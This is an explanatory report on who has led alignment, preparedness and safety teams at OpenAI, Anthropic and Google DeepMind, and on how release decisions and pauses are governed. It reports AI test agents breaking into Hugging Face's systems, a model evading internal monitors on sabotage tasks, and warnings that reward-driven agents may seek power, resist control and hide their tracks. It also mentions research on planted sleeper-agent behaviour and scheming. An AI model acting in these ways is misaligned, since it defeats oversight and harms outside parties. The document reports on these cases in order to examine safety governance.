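# The people who have led alignment, safety and preparedness teams at frontier AI companies

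## What safety leads do, and who held the first posts

Frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, employ people to make those models behave as intended and to judge whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI had such people by 2016. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have since assigned similar work, though not always to a single leader. Job titles vary by company and year. Some people in these posts have stayed for many years, some left within months, and a few said publicly that their employer was not taking the risks seriously enough.

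### The kinds of post

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The head of an alignment team runs research, choosing which training methods to try and which failures to study, and passes the results to the people who train the company's products. The head can influence how a model turns out, but OpenAI's written procedure gives the post no vote of its own on whether to release it.

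Preparedness is OpenAI's name for measuring whether models could cause catastrophic harm and setting the safeguards required. Elsewhere the usual term is frontier risk. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. The listed duties were to develop threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could come about), test what models can do, set risk thresholds, and determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The job was listed under Safety Systems, the OpenAI organisation that works to make deployed models safe and runs many of their safety tests.

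Other teams look after products already in use. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write and enforce the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, and share what they learn with the researchers. The head of such a team has more say over what customers may do than over what the next model should be.

Google DeepMind has preferred the term AGI safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI safety post usually combines alignment research with some frontier risk work, aimed partly at systems that do not exist yet.

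### Who can stop a release

If a new model may be able to carry out cyberattacks, for example, staff following OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, so that the score reflects what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts.

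OpenAI set two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

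Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The advisory group judges whether the protections suffice and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group's participation; OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to the 2025 job listing, the head of preparedness "determines" when a model needs restrictions, but under these rules that determination is advisory.

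The procedure was applied to a real case in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

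On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. It also disclosed a longer hold on the largest planned run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The company also described an alarm system for training runs. Automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on call can therefore stop a training run, but the chief executive and the board still hold the power to stop a release.

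By 1 September, OpenAI had judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. However, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks. Under OpenAI's rules, only the chief executive can decide to accept a leftover risk of that sort.

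Whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt is debatable, because it never stopped Astra outright and some training continued under the stricter controls. On a strict reading, the commitment applied from 7 August, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI wrote the framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The company could reply that by 7 August it had specified the controls and let only compliant work continue. It may also rewrite such a rule. Anthropic had once committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, and Axios reported that it rolled back the commitment in February 2026.

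OpenAI issued its announcements about Astra in the company's name and did not say who made the finding, ordered the pause or approved the release. Outsiders had particular trouble working this out. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, had reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards by stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release.

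Thresholds are common in the industry. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of all six companies named above. The policies otherwise differ a good deal, so OpenAI's division of powers is one of several arrangements.

### Who counts as a safety lead

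A safety lead is someone whom the company or a reliable report names as head or co-head of a team for alignment, preparedness, frontier risk or AGI safety. Team heads manage the researchers or testers and are responsible for their work. Executive sponsors, internal advisers and board directors count only if they also head a team. An executive sponsor is a senior officer whose wider portfolio includes safety, and who may never manage a safety researcher directly. Members of an internal advisory group weigh evidence and make recommendations, while directors on a board committee oversee the people who make the decisions. A head of responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, misuse and product harms, counts if the job also includes frontier risk.

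The rule relies on titles, which do not always show who does the daily work. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over preparedness at OpenAI in 2024, Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team's day-to-day operations, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI had removed Candela's predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, that July without announcing it, and it did not announce Candela's later departure from the post either. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported Mądry's removal.

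Records of these changes are patchy. The best source for a date is a statement that the company or the person published at the time, followed by a staff memo that a reporter has seen, and then a report in a named outlet. A LinkedIn profile usually gives only a month, and its owner may update it late or never. A job advertisement can also show that a post has no permanent holder, as OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness did in December 2025. Even when there is a formal announcement, staff may have heard the news earlier. OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, but staff had heard of it at a meeting earlier that month.

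Sometimes even the team's existence is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Where neither side has published enough to settle such a dispute, this report gives both accounts.

### Why silence on leaving is weak evidence

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticising it may have had no criticisms, or they may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

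On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. She wrote that it barred them for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

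Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day on X. In the post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision had been in place since 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

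Vox then obtained internal documents showing that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign or risk their equity, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Altman said OpenAI had never cancelled any equity, but that does not rebut the finding, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it.

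On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released most of them from the ban on criticism. Anyone still under the old terms could not have told anyone so. Ordinary confidentiality obligations also remained. Neowin reported that one former employee said papers he had signed on joining still kept him from speaking completely freely.

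A quiet exit from OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what the person thought. A quiet exit after that date is somewhat stronger evidence, though former staff may still hold shares or want to work with old colleagues again. Open criticism from the earlier period deserves extra weight because anyone who spoke then had reason to fear a large financial penalty.

### The first posts, to early 2021

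Shane Legg had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence before he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He was its chief scientist and the senior figure behind its safety research, a role somewhere between team head and executive sponsor. The early researchers included Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna. Their papers are better evidence of when the group was active than any announcement. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how to keep a learning system from resisting or seeking interruption by its operators. In 2017 Leike, Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, with others, published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for problems such as unwanted side effects.

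Dario Amodei was OpenAI's first head of safety research. He came from Google, where he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The paper recast worries about advanced AI as problems that engineers could work on immediately, such as systems that collect their reward without doing the intended task. In December 2020 OpenAI credited him with four and a half years of contributions, which puts his arrival in mid-2016. Paul Christiano joined soon afterwards and later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. In 2017 he, Amodei, Leike and Legg co-wrote, with others, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the system trained to score well by that prediction. Companies later used descendants of this method to train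 chatbots.

By the time he left, Amodei was vice president of research and set OpenAI's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. He left with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The company had launched its first commercial product earlier that year. In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, with the stated aim of integrating research, product and safety more closely. Altman called safety "a key part" of her new role, which made her an executive sponsor in the sense above.

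The group founded the new project, Anthropic, in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. The other founders who had worked at OpenAI included his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The December announcement does not suggest a dispute over safety, and Amodei stresses a shared goal in it. But it was a company's farewell to a senior colleague, and if Kwon's date is right, the exit provision was already in force. That does not establish that any of the founders signed it.

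Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, separately from the Anthropic group, and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the same month to lead its alignment work.

The companies and their safety staff have disagreed ever since about whether safety needs a separate team with its own head or belongs inside the research groups that build the models. Safety-minded people also disagree about whether they do more good by staying at a frontier company or leaving. A third dispute is over whether one named person must answer for overall safety or several people and committees can share the responsibility.

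## OpenAI: separate safety teams or safety within research

OpenAI has tried both separate safety teams and safety within research. Since 2023 it has run four specialised safety teams, each with its own head. It dissolved three of them and, by one account, the fourth. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under a vice president whose job also covers research.

| Team | Lead | In post | What followed |
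|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Jan Leike | January 2021 to July 2023 | Co-led Superalignment |
| Superalignment | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both resigned; OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Alignment | John Schulman | May to August 2024 | Left for Anthropic |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to work on AI reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Moved to healthcare; post empty until 2026 |
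| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Reportedly moved to self-improving AI |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Left the company in November 2024 |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left the company |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | First named as interim head |
| AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Resigned; other teams absorbed his |
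| Mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Chief futurist until July 2026 |

### Superalignment and the promise of compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to align systems more capable than humans. Leike, who already ran alignment, led the team with Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that this was not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power.

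According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised computing power. OpenAI had spread the pledge over four years and the team lasted ten months, so the company could have argued that it was behind schedule rather than in breach. However, Leike said his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He posted this six days before OpenAI began releasing former staff from their agreements not to criticise it, so he was taking a financial risk or believed he was.

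Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer on behalf of both. He called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Neither man said in these replies whether the team had received its compute.

Schulman, another co-founder, then took over alignment and stayed for about three months. When he left, he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research, and that he was not leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment. This is evidence against Leike's account, since Schulman had led the same work and was freer to complain once he left in August 2024. But Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety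 had gone.

### Preparedness, with and without a head

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, with Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge. Obsolete dates it to December, when OpenAI published the first version of the team's rules, the Preparedness Framework, but October is the better date.

Mądry stayed in the post until July 2024. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company told staff it had given him a different role in its research organisation. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person at OpenAI with both a safety role and any real power. The source was anonymous, and Weng and Schulman also held senior safety posts that summer, but the remark suggests that a safety lead's influence at OpenAI depended heavily on the person.

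Candela succeeded him but left the role after about eight months, announcing on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not replace him. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The company had put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that advises on releases. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group and, according to the spokesperson, decided which safeguards a model needed.

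The new arrangement started awkwardly. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported the same month that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, a description OpenAI called unfair. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed the updated framework but pointed out that it dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Not all of this can be blamed on the empty post, since Candela had moved only about three weeks earlier and the shorter testing times probably began while he was still in charge.

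In December 2025 OpenAI again sought a single head of preparedness, at a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job" and mentioned cyberattacks, biology and systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg named Mądry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, which suggests that Candela's time in the post had attracted little notice.

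OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would make changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was not much time. OpenAI had gone almost a year without a named head, and its decision to appoint one again gives some support to the view that shared responsibility had not been enough, although the company never said so.

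### Safety systems moves under research

The head of Safety Systems works closer to the products than an alignment researcher does. Weng held the post until 2024, then spent her last months at OpenAI as vice president of research and safety. After leaving that November, she joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Schulman joined in February 2025.

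Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng. According to Stan, he worked on alignment, preparedness evaluations and a training method that rewards models for following written rules. In July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese as vice president of research and safety. Weng had held the same title in 2024, although Stan described the role as newly created. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in under two years.

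Chen's reorganisation made Jain interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent head. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have confirmed her in the post by then, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

### Two smaller teams

Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on AGI readiness, which he defined as being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI divided his team among other departments, The Obsolete Newsletter reported. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish. In his farewell he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company was on course to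 be ready in time was a separate question.

Achiam became head of mission alignment in September 2024, on the day Murati announced she was leaving. The team worked on keeping AI, in OpenAI's words, "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the company had disbanded the team, given its members other roles and made Achiam chief futurist, a job focused on AI's long-term effects on society. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described the new job as a sinecure without his former right to review products before launch. OpenAI said the staff still did similar work.

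Achiam left on 24 July 2026. He gave no specific grievance and wrote that people could now also pursue the mission outside the leading laboratories. His departure is easy to confuse with Heidecke's, which happened at about the same time. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) is about Achiam, although Heidecke ran Safety Systems.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

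On 17 August 2026, the technology press picked up a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added that the company called this streamlining before its planned stock market listing, and that nobody seemed to have lost their job.

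An OpenAI spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe separate leads for separate risks, and neither names anyone whose only job is to head Preparedness. They disagree about whether a group organized this way still counts as a team. OpenAI can fairly say that the work continues and that one executive is responsible for it. The Financial Times' version more naturally describes what happened to the post that Altman had advertised eight months earlier, because Jain also runs all of Safety Systems.

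Scandinaro seems to have lost the title of head of preparedness but stayed at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, Dent (2026) wrote that Scandinaro was apparently no longer in that role, and other press accounts said he would now focus on the implications of self-improving AI. He may therefore be the self-improvement lead mentioned in OpenAI's reply, which named none of the three.

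### The case for a separate team

Safety researchers need the same chips and engineers as product teams. The argument for a separate safety team is that a manager who controls both will usually favor the product, because it has a launch date and waiting customers, while the benefit of a safety project may be that an accident doesn't happen. A safety team with its own head can take a dispute over resources to the chief executive. If it also has a guaranteed budget, it can keep working until the dispute is settled.

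Leike's experience is the best evidence for this. He had a public promise of resources and led the team with a co-founder, yet he still reported a shortage. But Superalignment was a separate team, so the same facts show that separation alone does not guarantee adequate resources. OpenAI had published no schedule for providing the compute, and outsiders could not check whether it had done so. The team was also easy to close once its two leaders had left. Leike's experience is therefore an argument for protecting safety resources, which a company could also do within a research department.

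Brundage's complaint about publishing limits concerns another kind of independence, the freedom to publish. A separate team does not help the public much if the company decides what it may say. The issue came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Achiam, by then a former employee, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But he argued that OpenAI needed to say what type of information could justify such a drastic step, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Unless OpenAI does so, outsiders cannot tell whether it is enforcing ordinary discipline or punishing dissent.

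David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led transparency work on the safety team, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quoted his proposal to copy the layers of backup and slow planning that keep one person's mistake in a nuclear plant from becoming a disaster.

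华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese account of the essay, gives more of Robinson's reasoning. He wrote that in three and a half years he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He described a training run this summer in which the monitors raised an alarm but did not shut the model off, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. The alarm procedure that OpenAI described in August gives staff 30 minutes, so if that limit already applied, they missed it by two hours. Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow more safety experience from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted them to hold off building much stronger systems until scientists can make sure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching.

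People who want a separate team can cite the essay, but it does not fully support their position. Robinson, who worked on a safety team and helped write its rules, blamed the culture around them. On his account, a new reporting line would change little in a company that kept rushing.

### The case for safety within research

Many safeguards have to be built into a model during training. A team outside the research organisation may not see the model until most of the important choices have been made, when it can only test the model and object. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training the model hear about problems earlier and can change the training data or the rewards. Their presence also makes it harder for everyone else to treat safety as another department's job.

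OpenAI's leaders have made similar arguments since Brockman's reply to Leike in 2024. The company presented its July 2026 changes to the Preparedness team as a deeper integration of safety into development, and Brockman connected them with OpenAI's technical advances, Calcalist reported. Earlier that month, Chen had applied the idea in a memo that put one executive in charge of both research and safety.

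Some later events support placing safety within research. Within weeks of the merger, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. Around the start of October, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A research organisation that overruled its safety staff would have done neither. Earlier in the summer, a separate Preparedness team with a new and well-regarded head had not prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Preventing the break-in was perhaps not the team's job, since it assessed what models could do and other staff may have been responsible for the test environment.

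This evidence doesn't settle whether safety teams should be separate or sit within research. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the break-in and might have paused under any structure. The long delay that Robinson described also came after the company had tightened its security in response to the break-in. Integration also has a drawback when research and safety disagree, because Glaese can settle the dispute herself and the chief executive may never hear that anyone objected. The Safety Advisory Group is another route for objections, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members.

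OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These are changes to practice, as he had requested, but he had concluded that the pressure for them must come from outside the company.

### Why Christiano joined the board

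Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI before leaving in January 2021, returned on 9 September 2026 to join the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. A few weeks later, in the Atlantic essay, Robinson quoted Christiano's warning about loss of control.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His first reason was that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, and each improvement would then produce better automated researchers. He thought six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. His second reason was that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power, resist control and cover its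 tracks. He wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests this danger is no longer only theoretical.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

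As a director, Christiano manages no safety researchers and has no share of the compute to defend, but he sits on a board that can overrule the chief executive. No head of alignment, preparedness or safety systems at OpenAI has had that power. To use it well, he needs to know what is going wrong, and he depends largely on the staff who now work under Jain and Glaese to tell him.

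## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: staying, leaving and speaking out

Anthropic divides safety work among several team heads and holds one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for its rules on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind has a head of AI safety and alignment, but councils of senior staff review the most serious risks. People in these jobs have said publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone, and critics have asked why they keep helping to build it.

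### Anthropic's team heads

| Person | Post at Anthropic | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sam McCandlish | Responsible Scaling Officer | 2023 to October 2024 |
| Jared Kaplan | Responsible Scaling Officer | From October 2024 |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability | From 2021 |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment stress-testing; by some accounts, all of alignment science | From January 2024; wider title reported September 2026 |
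| Jan Leike | Alignment science (co-lead) | Joined May 2024 |
| Ethan Perez | Adversarial robustness | In post by 2024 |
| Sam Bowman | A technical safety research group | In post by September 2024 |
| Logan Graham | Frontier Red Team | In post by 2024 |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research | Early 2025 to February 2026 |

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he resigned from OpenAI, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. TechCrunch reported at the time that he would report to Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, and that researchers already working on scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check) would report to Leike. He has since described himself as co-lead of the Alignment Science team.

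Sources give Hubinger different titles. His forum profile, which shows a comment about a model Anthropic released in May 2025, lists him as head of alignment stress-testing. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger leads alignment science. He may have taken on the wider job in between, perhaps alongside Leike, whose title of "co-lead" allows for a second person. Or reporters may have simplified Hubinger's title.

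The stress-testing job is an odd one for a company to create. In *evhub's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger wrote that one of the team's core responsibilities was to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he asked outsiders for suggestions. One reader praised the team's work but doubted that it would challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. The reader's example was *Sleeper Agents*, the team's paper on models whose planted bad behaviour survived standard safety training. The result did not force Anthropic to change course, because it had already been investing in other methods. Another comment proposed a harder target: Anthropic seemed to act as though models were quite unlikely, perhaps 3%, to be scheming, and strong evidence against that might change its whole approach.

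The other heads cover narrower ground, though Sam Bowman wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that his research group had a broad and long-term mandate. Perez led work on making models resist deliberate misuse, and Olah leads research on what happens inside them. Graham's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. In 2025 it was part of the policy division under another co-founder, Jack Clark, so its findings did not have to pass through the managers who trained the model.

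Alignment at Anthropic looks more like the integrated structure that OpenAI adopted in 2026. The team's tasks, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, include developing methods to train Claude, the company's AI model, and testing the results. Leike, who had run a separate team at OpenAI, joined a research organisation at Anthropic and reported to its head.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

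Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and McCandlish oversaw it for the first year. AI Productivity reported that Kaplan took over in October 2024, while McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Anthropic revised the policy at the same time and expanded the duties of the officer who oversees it. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* still listed Kaplan in that role in June 2026.

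Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources and settles questions of interpretation. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, then the chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They must promptly share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

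Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors are imposing similar risks anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, those two signatures are not enough, and the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report. This rule is useful because it brings in outsiders when commercial pressure is most likely to distort the reasoning.

The arrangement gives a named person more formal power than any safety lead has at OpenAI. But Kaplan also runs the science. If Leike still reports to him, Kaplan both manages the people who align the models and judges whether the models are safe enough. Similarly, Mia Glaese now answers for both research and safety at OpenAI. Anthropic has some safeguards against this conflict. Staff can report breaches to an executive who does not work for the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at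 least one recipient must be a director. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The officer's judgement has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the rules. The company now commits to delay in two main situations. One is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models but no strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In the more likely case of a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic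 would "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company was removing them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not tied these terms to vested equity, so what people said when they left in 2026 is fairly good evidence of their views.

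### Google DeepMind's leads and councils

Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research group in 2023. The titles below are those in use in 2024 and 2025.

| Person | Post at Google DeepMind | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist; leads the AGI Safety Council | Co-founder, 2010; this title from 2023 |
| Anca Dragan | Head of AI safety and alignment | From early 2024 |
| Rohin Shah | AGI safety and alignment research | Joined 2020 |
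| Allan Dafoe | Director of frontier safety and governance | Joined 2021 |
| Neel Nanda | Mechanistic interpretability | In post by 2024 |

Shah, Dragan and their colleague Seb Farquhar described the structure in an August 2024 post. Dragan, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the whole AI safety and alignment organisation. It included both the people who did safety training on the current Gemini models and a team concerned with existential risk from later ones. Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr led the existential risk team, with Legg as executive sponsor. That team included Nanda's group, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers.

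Legg had moved closer to the sponsor's role since DeepMind's early years. He leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility work, co-chaired the second council in 2025.

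Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, gave these councils more than an advisory role. The February 2025 version required staff to draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning it was close to a dangerous capability. "Appropriate" governance bodies then had to review and approve the plan. The framework named the two councils and a Google compliance council as examples but didn't specify which had to act. A council may catch an error that one executive would miss, but if a plan is bad, outsiders will find it harder than at Anthropic to tell whose decision it was.

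### Three departures from Anthropic

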